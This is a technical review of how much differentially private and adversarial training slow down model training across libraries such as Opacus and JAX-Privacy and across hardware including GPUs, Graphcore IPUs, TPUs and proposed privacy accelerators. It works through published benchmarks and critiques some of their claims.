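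Images reach large values of T sooner, because every point in a layer's output counts as a position. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) calculates the memory needed for VGG-11, an image network, on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. In the first layer, the shortcut needs 5 billion numbers per image, or 20 gigabytes, to find the length of a gradient with only 1,700 entries. In one of the last layers, it needs only 2 numbers for a gradient with 100 million entries. The paper's method, mixed ghost clipping, uses either the shortcut or separate gradients in each layer, whichever needs less memory. This cuts the total to 3.4 million numbers per image, compared with 5.3 billion for the shortcut alone and 133 million for separate gradients alone.

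"Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy" reports that private training took less than twice as long as ordinary training for all the image models it examined, but some of its measurements are higher. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in batches of 256 on a V100, an epoch took 14 seconds without privacy and 37 with mixed ghost clipping, or 2.6 times as long. Ghost clipping alone took 59 seconds, and Opacus ran out of memory.

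Ghost clipping also needs special code for each kind of layer, and mistakes in that code are hard to notice. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that efficient methods usually assume that software can compute the gradient's length separately for each group of parameters and then combine the results. Some language models use one matrix both to read words in and to predict the next word. That matrix's gradient is the sum of two parts, one from each use, and its length depends partly on the angle between them. A program that ignores the angle may underestimate the length and clip too little, which would break the privacy guarantee.

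### How much slowdown is left?

Compilers and better parallel code removed the worst overheads before book-keeping existed. Subramani and colleagues cite one project in which privacy raised the training time from 12 minutes to 14 hours, a factor of 70. They rewrote DP-SGD in JAX using vectorization, which applies code written for one example to many examples at once, and just-in-time compilation, which turns the whole training step into machine code and merges operations so that the program accesses memory less often. For a network that reads text one word at a time, an epoch of private training fell from 407 seconds with the best earlier program to 8.2 seconds in JAX, compared with 3.6 seconds without privacy. The gain was smaller for an image network on CIFAR-10, where private training fell from 12 seconds to 7.3 and ordinary training took 1.7.

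In a benchmark on V100 and A100 GPUs, default Opacus was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower than ordinary training on vision transformers and 4 to 8 times slower on ResNets. Ghost clipping roughly halved the slowdown. The fastest private version was a JAX program with correct Poisson subsampling, which was about 1.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch training.

That last comparison crosses frameworks, so the factor of 1.2 includes any difference in speed between JAX and PyTorch as well as the slowdown from privacy. In *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training of a small transformer in JAX processed 2,691 examples per second and private training processed 1,826, an overhead factor of about 1.5. The private JAX program was still faster than ordinary training in PyTorch (1,683), so comparing it with PyTorch would hide the slowdown from privacy.

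McKenna and colleagues present JAX-Privacy, a library that Google has used to train VaultGemma, a private language model with a billion parameters. The library processes one small group of examples at a time, computing their separate gradients in parallel, clipping each one and adding it to a running total. This limits memory use without the special code that ghost clipping requires. McKenna and colleagues compared JAX-Privacy with Opacus on an RTX 3060, a consumer GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, using models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. The overhead factors below, calculated from their throughput figures, compare each library with ordinary training in the same framework.

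| Type of model | JAX-Privacy compared with JAX | Opacus compared with PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (images) | 2.0 to 2.4 | 5.6 to 10.5 |
| State-space model (sequences) | 1.0 to 1.2 | 5.2 to 7.0 |
| Transformer (sequences) | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.6 |

The Opacus figures for the two sequence models exclude the largest size, for which McKenna and colleagues report no result. They used Opacus with its default settings, although it now also offers a faster clipping method for some kinds of layer. The test used artificial data, so its timings exclude the time needed to load real examples and draw Poisson batches. The developers of one of the libraries ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

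Even so, image networks have the largest overhead in the table, as they do in the other measurements. Better software has reduced the slowdown to a factor of between 1 and 1.6 for sequence models and a little over 2 for convolutional networks, and nobody has proved that the remaining overhead is unavoidable.

In some cases the slowdown almost disappears. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2023) used JAX on an older Nvidia P100 to train a 78-million-parameter model that predicts clicks on advertisements. With batches of 32, ordinary training ran at 62.7 steps per second, ghost clipping at 28.6, and a program that computed a separate gradient for each example at 7.5. That last program ran out of memory at a batch size of 64. With batches of 1,024, ghost clipping ran at 14.07 steps per second and ordinary training at 14.17. Ghost clipping does more arithmetic,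 so something else, perhaps moving data, probably limited the speed of both. Large batches also improve accuracy in private training, although they have drawbacks.

### Custom GPU code

*FlashDP* goes beyond a general compiler by using GPU code written specifically for DP-SGD. The code computes a block of per-example gradients in the chip's small, fast memory, measures and clips them there, and writes only their noisy sum back to main memory. On four A100s, it trained the 13-billion-parameter language model Llama-13B at 90% of the speed of non-private training. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, the figure was 64% to 89%.

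In the same tests, ghost clipping was slower than Opacus in most cases where both ran with texts of 1,024 positions and equal batch sizes. With the smallest GPT-2 and a batch size of one, ghost clipping ran at 20% of the speed of ordinary training and Opacus at 32%. But ghost clipping used less memory, so it could run with some batches that were too large for Opacus.

FlashDP gains some of its speed from a change to the algorithm. Standard DP-SGD clips an example's whole gradient, so it has to finish every layer before it can compute the clipping factor. FlashDP clips each layer separately, so it can finish one layer before starting the next. The privacy guarantee can stay the same if the layer limits are low enough, for example C/√m each in a network with m layers, where C is the limit for the whole gradient. The clipped gradients are different, so accuracy may change, although FlashDP cites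 earlier work that found similar accuracy for language models. Its speed comparisons are fair in this respect, because all the private methods clipped by layer.

### Shuffled batches and overstated privacy

Like Abadi and colleagues, many developers save time by shuffling the data into equal batches, but report the ε calculated for Poisson subsampling. Shuffling puts every record in exactly one batch per epoch, while Poisson subsampling may put a record in several batches or in none. If the average Poisson batch holds 1% of the data, a record has a 37% chance of being left out of all 100 batches in an epoch, and this uncertainty helps to hide it.

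Google Research compared the two methods at the same δ and number of steps, and found that shuffling can have a much higher ε when the noise is low. Earlier analysis had covered only one epoch of training, but Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found substantial gaps over many epochs too in *Scalable DP-SGD*. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* also concludes that the usual calculation greatly overstates the privacy guarantees of shuffled programs. The gap depends on the noise and the other settings, so there is no standard correction for a published ε.

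The problem doesn't show up in the training results, because the choice of sampling method hardly affects accuracy. McKenna and colleagues warn that faulty privacy code often seems to work too well, with training running smoothly and accuracy improving.

Developers shuffle because Poisson subsampling is inconvenient. The program must be able to fetch any record at any time, which is difficult when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Batch sizes also vary. With 50,000 records and an average batch of 500, the standard deviation is about 22, so most batches contain between 455 and 545 records. A JAX program compiles its training step for one batch size and has to recompile it for each new size.

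The solution is to round batches up to a fixed size and give the surplus examples a weight of zero. If the program works in groups of 64, a batch of 510 becomes eight full groups with two surplus examples. On average, this adds about 6% to the number of gradient computations for batches of around 500, and less for larger batches. JAX-Privacy includes tools for this, and the fastest private program in the V100 and A100 benchmark does the same. Correct sampling therefore requires little extra computation. A developer who shuffles instead has to report a higher ε or add more noise.

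### Low-precision arithmetic

Ordinary training gets much of its speed on recent chips from rounding numbers more coarsely. The A100's TF32 format covers the same range as standard 32-bit numbers but keeps only 10 bits of precision after the leading digit. In the V100 and A100 benchmark, TF32 sped up ordinary training more as the vision transformers grew, but for private training the gain rose only up to ViT-Base and then shrank. Accuracy with Opacus was almost the same (87.3% without TF32 and 87.5% with it), and TF32 saved no memory.

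TF32's effect on privacy is less clear. The proof for DP-SGD assumes noise that can take any value, but a computer can represent only certain numbers. Some results may therefore be possible with one dataset and impossible with another, which would reveal more than ε allows. Every floating-point program has this weakness, and coarser rounding may make it worse. Rounding errors in a gradient's computed length could also let the clipped gradient slightly exceed the limit C. Methods that draw noise from a fixed grid of values avoid the first problem, but they are less convenient and may lower accuracy, especially at low precision. How fast they would run in TF32 is unknown.

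## Does the overhead differ between existing chips?

Private training is slower than ordinary training by about the same factor on Nvidia's V100 and A100. The choice of software and model affects this factor far more. For other chips, most figures come from separate studies of different models, so they don't show how much of the overhead is due to the chip.

### V100 and A100

In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Training of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) benchmarked private training software on V100 and A100 GPUs. They fine-tuned ViT-Base with ordinary training, Opacus and several versions of ghost clipping, using identical software on both GPUs.

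On average, throughput was about 1.3 times higher on the A100 than on the V100, and for Opacus it was 1.46 times higher. The versions with ghost clipping gained about as much as ordinary training, so their overhead factors stayed about the same. The factor for Opacus fell by about 11% (1.3 / 1.46 = 0.89), which would reduce a factor of 3.5 on the V100 to 3.1 on the A100.

Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the way Opacus processes examples in parallel. Memory bandwidth may also have contributed. The A100 moves data about 1.7 times as fast as the V100, but its standard 32-bit arithmetic is only about 1.25 times as fast, so a program limited by memory bandwidth should gain more from the A100 than one limited by arithmetic.

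The A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory and the V100 had 32, but the relative difference in memory use between ordinary training and Opacus was the same on both. On the A100, ordinary training could process 268 images at a time and Opacus 35, a ratio of 7.7.

The A100 also supports TF32, which the V100 lacks. TF32 made ordinary training of the largest vision transformer, with 631 million parameters, nearly four times as fast. Private training, which gains most at the size of ViT-Base, ran about 2.3 times as fast in one example. Without TF32, private training of the largest model with Opacus took 3.1 times as long as ordinary training. If TF32 made private training of that model at most 2.3 times as fast, the ratio would rise to about 5 or more. A newer chip can therefore increase the overhead if its new features mainly help ordinary training.

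The overhead varies much more between models than between these two GPUs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports times for two image models on the same A100. Training a small network from scratch took 8.5 times as long with DP-SGD as without it (90.6 seconds per epoch versus 10.6). Fine-tuning a vision transformer took 1.5 times as long (571 seconds versus 389).

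### Training on many GPUs

Developers can shorten training by dividing each batch among several GPUs. At each step, the GPUs exchange their gradients so that they all make the same update. Private training doesn't require the GPUs to exchange more data, because each one can clip the gradients of its own examples, add them up and send only the total.

Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues trained ViT-Base on 1 to 80 V100s, in machines with four GPUs each. On 80 GPUs, private training with Opacus reached 69.2% of the ideal throughput, which is 80 times that of one GPU, while ordinary training reached 53.3%. Connections between machines are much slower than those within a machine. Private training takes longer to compute each step, so its GPUs exchange data less often and spend a smaller share of their time waiting for these connections.

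Suppose that private training is three times slower on one GPU. On 80 GPUs, the factor would be

3 × 0.533 / 0.692 ≈ 2.3

The overhead factor falls as GPUs are added only because ordinary training loses more efficiency than private training does. Private training uses about 1.4 times as much GPU time on 80 GPUs as on one.

Private training compares less favorably with ordinary training when both must finish in the same time. The researchers used Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from N processors as 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N), where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. They estimated p at 98.9% for ordinary training. In the example with a threefold gap, 80 GPUs running private training work as fast as 18.5 perfectly efficient GPUs running ordinary training. By the formula, ordinary training would need about 23 real GPUs to reach that speed. Private training would therefore need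 about 3.5 times as many GPUs, so its relative cost would be higher than on a single GPU.

Slower steps also don't fully explain the scaling results. If the exchange added the same number of seconds to both kinds of step, private training would have reached about 77% of the ideal. The shortfall may come from data loading. Most of the experiments used 16 data-loading processes, but distributed private training failed with more than one.

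Faster private training software would probably shrink the scaling advantage, because shorter steps would put more load on the network. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues tested only Opacus on many GPUs, as they weren't sure the faster clipping programs handled distributed gradients correctly.

### Graphcore's IPU

The largest reported speedup from a different chip, a factor of 15, comes from *NanoBatch Privacy* (2022). Lee, Krell and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on 16 Graphcore IPUs and on eight A100s. They chose these numbers to match the two systems in power and size. Three of the six authors worked for Graphcore.

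The factor of 15 compares 6,320 images per second on the IPUs with 420 on the A100s, both training privately. The A100s were running TensorFlow Privacy, a slow library. With Opacus, the same GPUs processed 2,200 images per second, which reduces the IPUs' advantage to a factor of 2.9. When both systems also accumulated gradients over large batches, an epoch took 205 seconds on the IPUs and 480 on the A100s, a factor of 2.3.

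Part of this advantage exists because the IPU system was also faster in ordinary training. In TensorFlow, the IPUs processed up to 7,480 images per second, about 2.5 times as many as the A100s, which processed up to 3,046. The tests also used different number formats, with 16-bit arithmetic for the IPU result and TF32 for the Opacus result.

The overhead factor shows more clearly how well each chip handles DP-SGD. On the IPUs, private training was only 1.2 to 1.3 times slower than ordinary training. On the A100s with TensorFlow Privacy, it was 2.4 times slower with eight images per GPU and 14 times slower with 32. Throughput fell as the batch grew, whereas GPU throughput normally rises, so most of this overhead probably comes from the software. Lee and colleagues give no ordinary PyTorch speed to compare with Opacus. Dividing the 3,046 images per second of ordinary TensorFlow training by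 Opacus's 2,200 gives a factor of about 1.4, but this mixes two frameworks.

The IPU may still suit private training. Its 1,472 cores can each run different instructions, and it has about 0.9 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory, so unlike a GPU it can process one image at a time efficiently. The gradient for a single image is already a per-example gradient, so the program can clip it immediately, without storing dozens of gradients.

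The IPU's low overhead may partly reflect a slow baseline, because Lee and colleagues used one image per chip in their IPU experiments. If larger batches would have sped up ordinary training, the true overhead is higher than 1.2 to 1.3.

### TPUs, newer GPUs, CPUs and small boards

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that DP-SGD processed images about 6.5 times more slowly than ordinary training on a Google TPUv3. The model was NFNet-F0, an image network trained on chest X-rays. McKenna and colleagues later measured slowdowns of only 2.0 to 2.4 times for image networks on a consumer GPU. Both studies used JAX, but their models and private training code differed, so the larger slowdown may be unrelated to the TPU.

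Many other studies report how fast private training runs on a chip but not how fast ordinary training does. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) gives private training speeds on TPUv3s for seven versions of the language model BERT, with 4.5 million to 729 million parameters. *DP-λCGD* (2026) gives running times on the A100 and the H100, but compares private methods only with each other. Its largest models ran on the H100 and the rest on the A100, so its results don't show how the two chips differ. Catal and colleagues compared private and ordinary training on an H100, but reported no overhead factors.

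*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) compares private training inside a secure area of a CPU with private training on a GPU. This measures the overhead of moving private training to the CPU, but doesn't show whether privacy adds more overhead on a CPU or on a GPU.

*P4* (2024) describes private training on two Raspberry Pi 4B boards, cheap single-board computers that stood in for small devices. The boards took 5.3 seconds on average to train a linear image classifier together. In an earlier phase, each drew 3.17 watts, 20% more than the baseline of 2.64 watts. *P4* concludes that the overhead is minimal, but the baseline appears to be an idle board. Ordinary training would also draw more power than an idle board, so the increase doesn't measure the overhead of privacy.

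Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, argue that privacy and robustness methods are hard to run on small devices, which have little memory, computing power and energy. This is plausible, but the overhead factor isn't necessarily higher on a small device than on a large GPU. A factor of 1.5 may be too much for a battery-powered sensor even if a factor of 3 is acceptable in a data center.

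No matched measurements turned up for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, AMD's GPUs or phones, though some may exist.

### The matched comparisons together

The table lists the comparisons in which the ordinary and protected runs used the same kind of chip and similar software. It leaves out runs that failed to produce a useful model. The factors are ratios of training time or throughput, except the CPU factor, which is a ratio of energy.

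| Chip | Method and model | Ordinary run | Overhead factor | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | DP with ghost clipping, advertising model | JAX | 1.0 to 2.2 | Denison and colleagues |
| Nvidia V100 | DP with Opacus, ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 3.5 | Kandakatla |
| Nvidia V100 | DP with mixed ghost clipping, ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 2.6 | Bu, Mao and Xu |
| Nvidia A100 | DP with Opacus, vision transformers | PyTorch | 2.6 to 3.2 | Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues |
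| Nvidia A100 | DP with Opacus, ResNets | PyTorch | 4 to 8 | Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues |
| Nvidia A100 | DP, small network and vision transformer | Ordinary SGD | 8.5 and 1.5 | *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* |
| Four A100s | DP with custom GPU code, language models | Ordinary training | 1.1 to 1.6 | *FlashDP* |
| Eight A100s | DP with TensorFlow Privacy, ResNet-50 | TensorFlow | 2.4 to 14 | Lee and colleagues |
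| 16 Graphcore IPUs | DP with adapted TensorFlow Privacy, ResNet-50 | TensorFlow | 1.2 to 1.3 | Lee and colleagues |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | DP with JAX-Privacy, three types of model | JAX | 1.0 to 2.4 | McKenna and colleagues |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | DP with Opacus, three types of model | PyTorch | 1.6 to 10.5 | McKenna and colleagues |
| Google TPUv3 | DP in JAX, NFNet-F0 | Ordinary SGD | 6.5 | *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* |
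| Nvidia V100 | Adversarial training with PGD, ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 4.1 | Kandakatla |
| Two CPUs | Adversarial training with FGSM, small network | Ordinary training | 3.2 to 3.3 | Hasan and colleagues |
| Nvidia A100 | FairCLIP, image and text model | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.0 to 2.8 | *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* |

On the A100 alone, the overhead factor for private training ranges from 1.1 to 14, which covers nearly every other value in the table. Knowing the chip therefore isn't enough to predict the overhead. The type of model and the library are better predictors. On the RTX 3060, for example, one medium-sized image network had an overhead factor of 10.5 with Opacus and 2.1 with JAX-Privacy.

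### Survival under attack on three GPUs

For robustness, *Survival of the Cheapest* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) compared Nvidia's P100, V100 and L4 GPUs. The L4 is newer and cheaper, and is built mainly for running finished models. The paper reports that models on the L4 survived attacks about 20% longer than on the V100, at 75% lower cost.

On each GPU, the researchers trained a network 1,000 times on each of three image datasets, varying settings such as the batch size and learning rate. They then attacked 100 test images with FGSM. For each run, they recorded how long the attack took to compute and how many of the attacked images the network got wrong.

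They analyzed the results with a method that engineers use to estimate how long machine parts last. S(t) is the probability that a model has not yet failed after t seconds of attack. An accelerated failure time model assumes that each condition stretches or compresses this curve:

S(t) = S₀(t/φ)

Here S₀ is the baseline curve and φ is the stretching factor. A φ of 1.2 means that every survival time is 20% longer.

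This formula uses computing time on the GPU being tested, so a slower chip can make a model seem more robust. If a V100 takes 1 millisecond to compute an altered image that fools a model, and a slower chip takes 1.2 milliseconds to compute the same image, the model on the slower chip survives 20% longer, although it is no harder to fool. An attacker with a copy of the model could also compute the attack on a faster chip.

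Other results in the paper support this reading. Accuracy under attack was about the same on all three GPUs, and the attack could reduce it to the level of random guessing. The time the model took to process an image predicted survival about as well as the size of the changes to the image. Meyers and colleagues tested an additional defense, which reduces the number of bits used for each input value, only on the L4. This may have affected the comparison.

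The 75% cost saving is also slightly overstated. At the listed prices of $0.81 per hour for the L4 and $2.55 for the V100, the L4 is 68% cheaper per hour. The cost of a training run also depends on how long it takes, so the L4 saves money only if it takes less than about 3.1 times as long as the V100.

Meyers and colleagues did not use adversarial training on any of the GPUs, so their results can't show whether its overhead differs between chips. There is reason to expect a smaller difference than for private training, because PGD consists mostly of the same forward and backward passes as ordinary training. A chip that speeds up one should speed up the other by a similar amount.

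### GPU choice and group accuracy

The choice of GPU can also change the trained model. In *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) trained copies of the same image models on Nvidia's T4, V100, A100 and L4, using the same random seed, data order and software versions. The copies still differed in accuracy, by more for some groups than for others.

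A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs differ in how they split large sums among their arithmetic units, which changes the order. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but every training step builds on the previous one, so copies of a model trained on different GPUs drift apart.

To explain why this affects some groups more, the researchers derived an approximate upper limit on the change in a group's average loss:

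change in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · ρ + ½ · λ · ρ²

Here ρ is the largest distance between the parameters of the copy on the reference GPU and those of any other copy. For each group, g is the gradient of the group's average loss at the end of training, and λ measures how sharply that loss curves.

Small groups tend to have larger gradients. When training reaches a minimum, the gradient over all the data is zero, so the groups' contributions must cancel out. If one group has 900 examples and the other 100, the smaller group's average gradient must be nine times as large. The curvature tends to be higher for groups with many examples that are hard for the model to classify.

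The measurements fit this explanation. In a set of face photographs labeled by ethnicity, the loss changed by up to 0.122 for the smallest group, "Others", and by 0.034 for the largest, "White". In a set of celebrity photographs, the changes were 0.23 for blond men and 0.025 for non-blond women. When the researchers removed four-fifths of the ship images from CIFAR-10, the change for ships rose from 0.017 to 0.046.

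Nelaturu and colleagues reduced the effect by adding a loss penalty for differences between groups in how close their examples are to the model's decision boundary. In the CIFAR-10 test with fewer ships, accuracy varied more across GPUs for some classes than for others, and the penalty reduced the largest such difference between classes from 1.91 to 0.77 percentage points.

These results don't show that any particular GPU is bad for minority groups. The limit depends only on how far apart two sets of parameters are, so it applies equally to two runs on the same GPU with different random seeds. The measure also ignores the direction of each change, so averaging over many seeds can't reduce it to zero even if no GPU is consistently worse. Comparing the results with the normal variation between seeds would show how much the choice of GPU adds.

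The paper also warns that a released model could perform worse for some groups on other hardware, but its experiments changed the GPU used for training, not the one used to run the finished model. Running a finished model on another chip changes only the rounding in each prediction, whereas in training the differences build up over thousands of steps. The results therefore matter mainly for developers who retrain a model on a different GPU. They should test its accuracy for each group again.

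### Missing comparisons

No study has compared both private and adversarial training with matched ordinary runs on several families of chips. Kandakatla tested both methods, but only on a V100. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues tested only private training, on two chips from the same manufacturer. Lee and colleagues compared chips from two manufacturers, but their matched GPU baseline used a slow library.

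It is therefore too early to say that the overhead follows a regular pattern from chip to chip. Private training was slower than ordinary training in nearly all the matched tests, on chips from Nvidia, Google and Graphcore, but by factors ranging from just above 1 to 14. The evidence for adversarial training comes from one GPU and one pair of CPUs, with different attacks and models.

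## Could hardware designed for the purpose remove the overhead?

The accelerators compared so far were designed for ordinary training. Researchers have also designed hardware for private training. It could probably remove much of the overhead of computing separate gradients, but most of these designs exist only in simulation. Most of the reported gains are also over other ways of training privately, so they don't show how close private training would come to the speed of ordinary training.

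### Thin matrices in a systolic array

Google's TPUs multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. *FlexSA* (2020) explains that each unit exchanges data only with its neighbors, which keeps data movement low. Software cuts large matrices into tiles, ideally ones that fill the whole grid.

A common arrangement holds one matrix still and moves the other through it. To multiply an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix on a grid of 128 by 128 units, the chip first loads up to 128 rows and 128 columns of the second matrix, one number per unit. The design in *A Gradient-Interleaved Scheduler for Energy-Efficient Backpropagation for Training Neural Networks* (2020) loads one row per cycle. The first matrix then enters from the side, and the sums accumulate down the columns. All the units have work only if K and N are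 both at least 128.

When the chip computes a layer's total gradient, K is the number of examples in the batch, so a batch of 128 fills the grid. For the gradient of a single example, K is 1 if the layer handles one list of inputs per example. The second matrix then has one row, which occupies 128 of the 16,384 units, or 0.8%. For a text with 32 positions, the matrix has 32 rows and occupies a quarter of the grid.

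Other arrays keep each result in place and pass both matrices through the grid. This doesn't help when K is 1, because each unit does only one multiplication while the numbers take about 255 cycles to travel from one corner of the grid to the opposite one.

### DiVa

DiVa, a chip design from the South Korean university KAIST, changes how numbers reach the units. KAIST's *EE Prof. Rhu, Minsoo's Team Build First-ever Privacy-aware A. I Semiconductor* (2022) describes two special parts. The first, which computes outer products, takes 128 of a layer's inputs a and 128 of the values e from the backward pass. Each unit multiplies one pair, aⱼ · eₖ, so all 16,384 units work at once, even for a single example.

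The second part is a set of adder trees, circuits that add numbers in pairs, then add the pair totals, and so on. They compute the length of each gradient as it leaves the grid. As Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) explain in *DataGuard*, a later study of private training hardware, the chip then doesn't have to fetch the gradients from memory again for this.

KAIST reports that DiVa trained privately 3.6 times as fast as Google's TPUv3 and about as fast as an Nvidia A100, with a tenth of the A100's resources. Its energy efficiency was 2.6 times that of a conventional systolic array. All these figures compare private training on different hardware. If private training slowed DiVa's test models on a TPUv3 by the factor of 6.5 measured there for an image network, private training on DiVa would still take about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training on the TPUv3. This is only a rough illustration,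 because the models and software differ.

Better software would probably shrink DiVa's advantage. Book-keeping, for example, relies mainly on large matrix multiplications, which a conventional array handles well.

### Correlated noise

DiVa speeds up the gradient computation, but in some newer methods of private training, the noise also adds substantial overhead. In DP-SGD, the noise at each step is independent of all earlier noise. The newer methods use correlated noise, which partly cancels the noise added at earlier steps, so less remains in the finished model and accuracy improves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cocoon* that Google already uses correlated noise to train models for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

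At step t, the program draws fresh Gaussian noise zₜ and adds this to the gradient:

ẑₜ = (zₜ − w₁ẑₜ₋₁ − w₂ẑₜ₋₂ − … ) / w₀

The w's are fixed weights, and the sum covers the previous b − 1 steps, where b is the band size. Suppose b = 2, w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 0.5, and the fresh noise for one parameter is 4 at the first step and 1 at the second. The program adds 4 at the first step and 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 at the second. The total is 3, compared with 5 for independent noise.

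To keep the same guarantee, the fresh noise must be 12% larger in this example if each record appears in only one batch. Over a long run, the total noise is still about 25% smaller. Correlated noise also restricts how the program may draw its batches.

The program has to store the noise from the previous b − 1 steps, and each step's noise is as large as the model. For OPT-1.3B, a language model with about 1.4 billion trainable parameters, one step's noise is 5.6 gigabytes, so a band size of 64 requires about 350 gigabytes. If the program stored only the random seeds, it would have to recompute every ẑ from the first step, because each one depends on the ones before it.

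Kim and colleagues measured the slowdown on a server with 256 gigabytes of main memory and eight Nvidia A5000 GPUs, each with 24 gigabytes of memory. They chose this server to represent what a small or mid-sized organization might own. The factors below compare correlated noise with DP-SGD using independent noise, so they exclude any overhead of DP-SGD itself.

| Model | GPUs used | Slowdown factor |
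|---|---|---|
| Recommendation models, band size 8 | 1 | 2.03 to 8.62 |
| Recommendation models, band size 16 | 1 | 6.28 to 14.49 |
| ViT-Large and OPT-350M, band size 16 | 1 to 4 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2 | 2.83 to 3.75 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4 | 1.30 to 2.31 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4 | 3.28 to 3.91 |

Private training slows recommendation models the most because they contain huge tables, with a row for each value of a feature, such as each product. A training step reads only a few rows and takes about a tenth of a second, but private training has to add noise to every row.

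For ViT-Large and OPT-350M, the stored noise fitted in main memory. Training took 0.6% to 18.2% longer when the GPU combined the old noise, and hardly any longer when the CPU combined it while the GPU trained. GPT-2 Large and OPT-1.3B also needed slower extension memory, which explains their larger slowdowns.

The overhead therefore depends on how much hardware the developer owns. Doubling the number of GPUs for GPT-2 Large moved some of the noise into GPU memory and cut the slowdown sharply. Earlier studies found little overhead partly because plenty of memory was available. One used 1,024 machines for a billion-parameter model. Correlated noise might barely slow training at a large company, while a small laboratory training the same model takes three times as long.

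### Cocoon's precomputed noise and near-memory device

Kim and colleagues built software, also called Cocoon, to reduce this slowdown. For recommendation models, it computes the noise for rarely used rows before training starts, then adds up each row's noise for the steps before training next reads that row. If training first reads a row at step 4, the program needs only the total noise for steps 1 to 3.

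This made training 2.33 to 10.82 times as fast as the better of two simpler programs. The largest gains came on an A100. Its faster arithmetic shortened the training itself but not the transfers of noise from main memory, so those transfers took up a larger share of the time.

The shortcut's guarantee holds only against a weaker attacker, who sees the finished model but not the updates made during training. The standard guarantee holds even if the attacker sees both. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a company that publishes only the final model, but not for federated learning, where a server receives the updates.

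For language models, Cocoon can use a near-memory device, which is a memory board with its own arithmetic units. The board combines the old noise where it is stored and sends back only the result. This made training 1.23 to 2.32 times as fast with batches of 1,024. With batches of 4,096, the device helped at only one of the three band sizes tested, because the longer training step already hid most of the delay. Private training often uses large batches, which limits the device's value.

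The board was a prototype built on a reprogrammable chip, and it copied data at only 5 to 7 gigabytes per second. Kim and colleagues calculated the results for 22 gigabytes per second, a speed they had measured on a similar memory board. They also estimated what it would cost to train GPT-2 XL with a band size of 64 in three ways:

| Where the noise is stored | Hardware cost | Peak power | Relative speed |
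|---|---|---|---|
| In the memory of 40 GPUs | $113,000 | 11.6 kW | 1 |
| Mostly in the main memory of three machines | $33,900 | 3.5 kW | 0.33 |
| In one machine with a near-memory device | $18,300 | 1.2 kW | 0.13 |

They conclude that the near-memory device is much more efficient than GPUs alone in both cost and power, but their own figures show only a modest advantage in power and none in cost. The machine with the device trains about 26% faster per watt than the GPUs and about 20% slower per dollar. Its main advantage is its low purchase price, which would let a laboratory with $20,000 train a model that otherwise needs more machines.

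### Enforcing privacy inside the chip

Other designs aim to make sure that private training really happens. In federated learning, a hospital may have to run a training program that belongs to another company, and it can't easily check whether the program clips gradients and adds noise correctly. DataGuard builds these checks into the accelerator:

1. The chip attaches a tag to every 512-byte block of data and treats all results as sensitive by default.
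2. Only a special instruction that adds noise can mark data as noised. The same instruction adds up the squares of the original numbers.
3. At the end of each round, an audit instruction checks that the square root of this total is within the clipping limit, and advances a counter.
4. A trusted program on the hospital's computer releases the data only if the tags, the check and the remaining privacy budget allow it.

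The training program can run any computation. Even if it sends patient records through the noise instruction, they can leave the machine only clipped to the limit and with the required noise added.

Sanjaya and colleagues simulated DataGuard on four accelerator designs, including the TPUv3 and DiVa. It caused an average slowdown of 0.09% to 0.20% and added 0.01% to the chip area. Both figures are relative to accelerators that already train privately. If private training takes 3 times as long as ordinary training, DataGuard would raise that to about 3.01 times.

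The basic version also reduces accuracy. It clips the gradient of the whole batch and adds up ε over the rounds, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 10. An extended version supports per-example clipping and random sampling. With these, the privacy loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the extended version can add less noise for the same budget. Its average slowdown was 0.31% to 0.55%, and the slowdown reached 2.08% for a small image network on DiVa.

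Doing the same in software could be much slower. Sanjaya and colleagues considered a program that wipes the accelerator's memory after every example, so that nothing can leak from one to the next. On a TPUv3, the wiping would take 0.3 seconds for a batch of eight, while the training step takes about 0.03 seconds. But DataGuard doesn't work on GPUs, because it can't track how data moves through their caches.

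### Proof of private training on ordinary GPUs

A company may also want to prove to a regulator that it trained a model privately, without showing the regulator its data. Cryptographic proofs can do this, but they can take over 1,000 times as long as the training, even for a model with only 10 million parameters.

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with, and that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Some server CPUs already have one, but CPUs train models slowly. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* estimates that training language models entirely inside such an environment would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training them privately on a GPU, and that training an image network would take 20 times as long.

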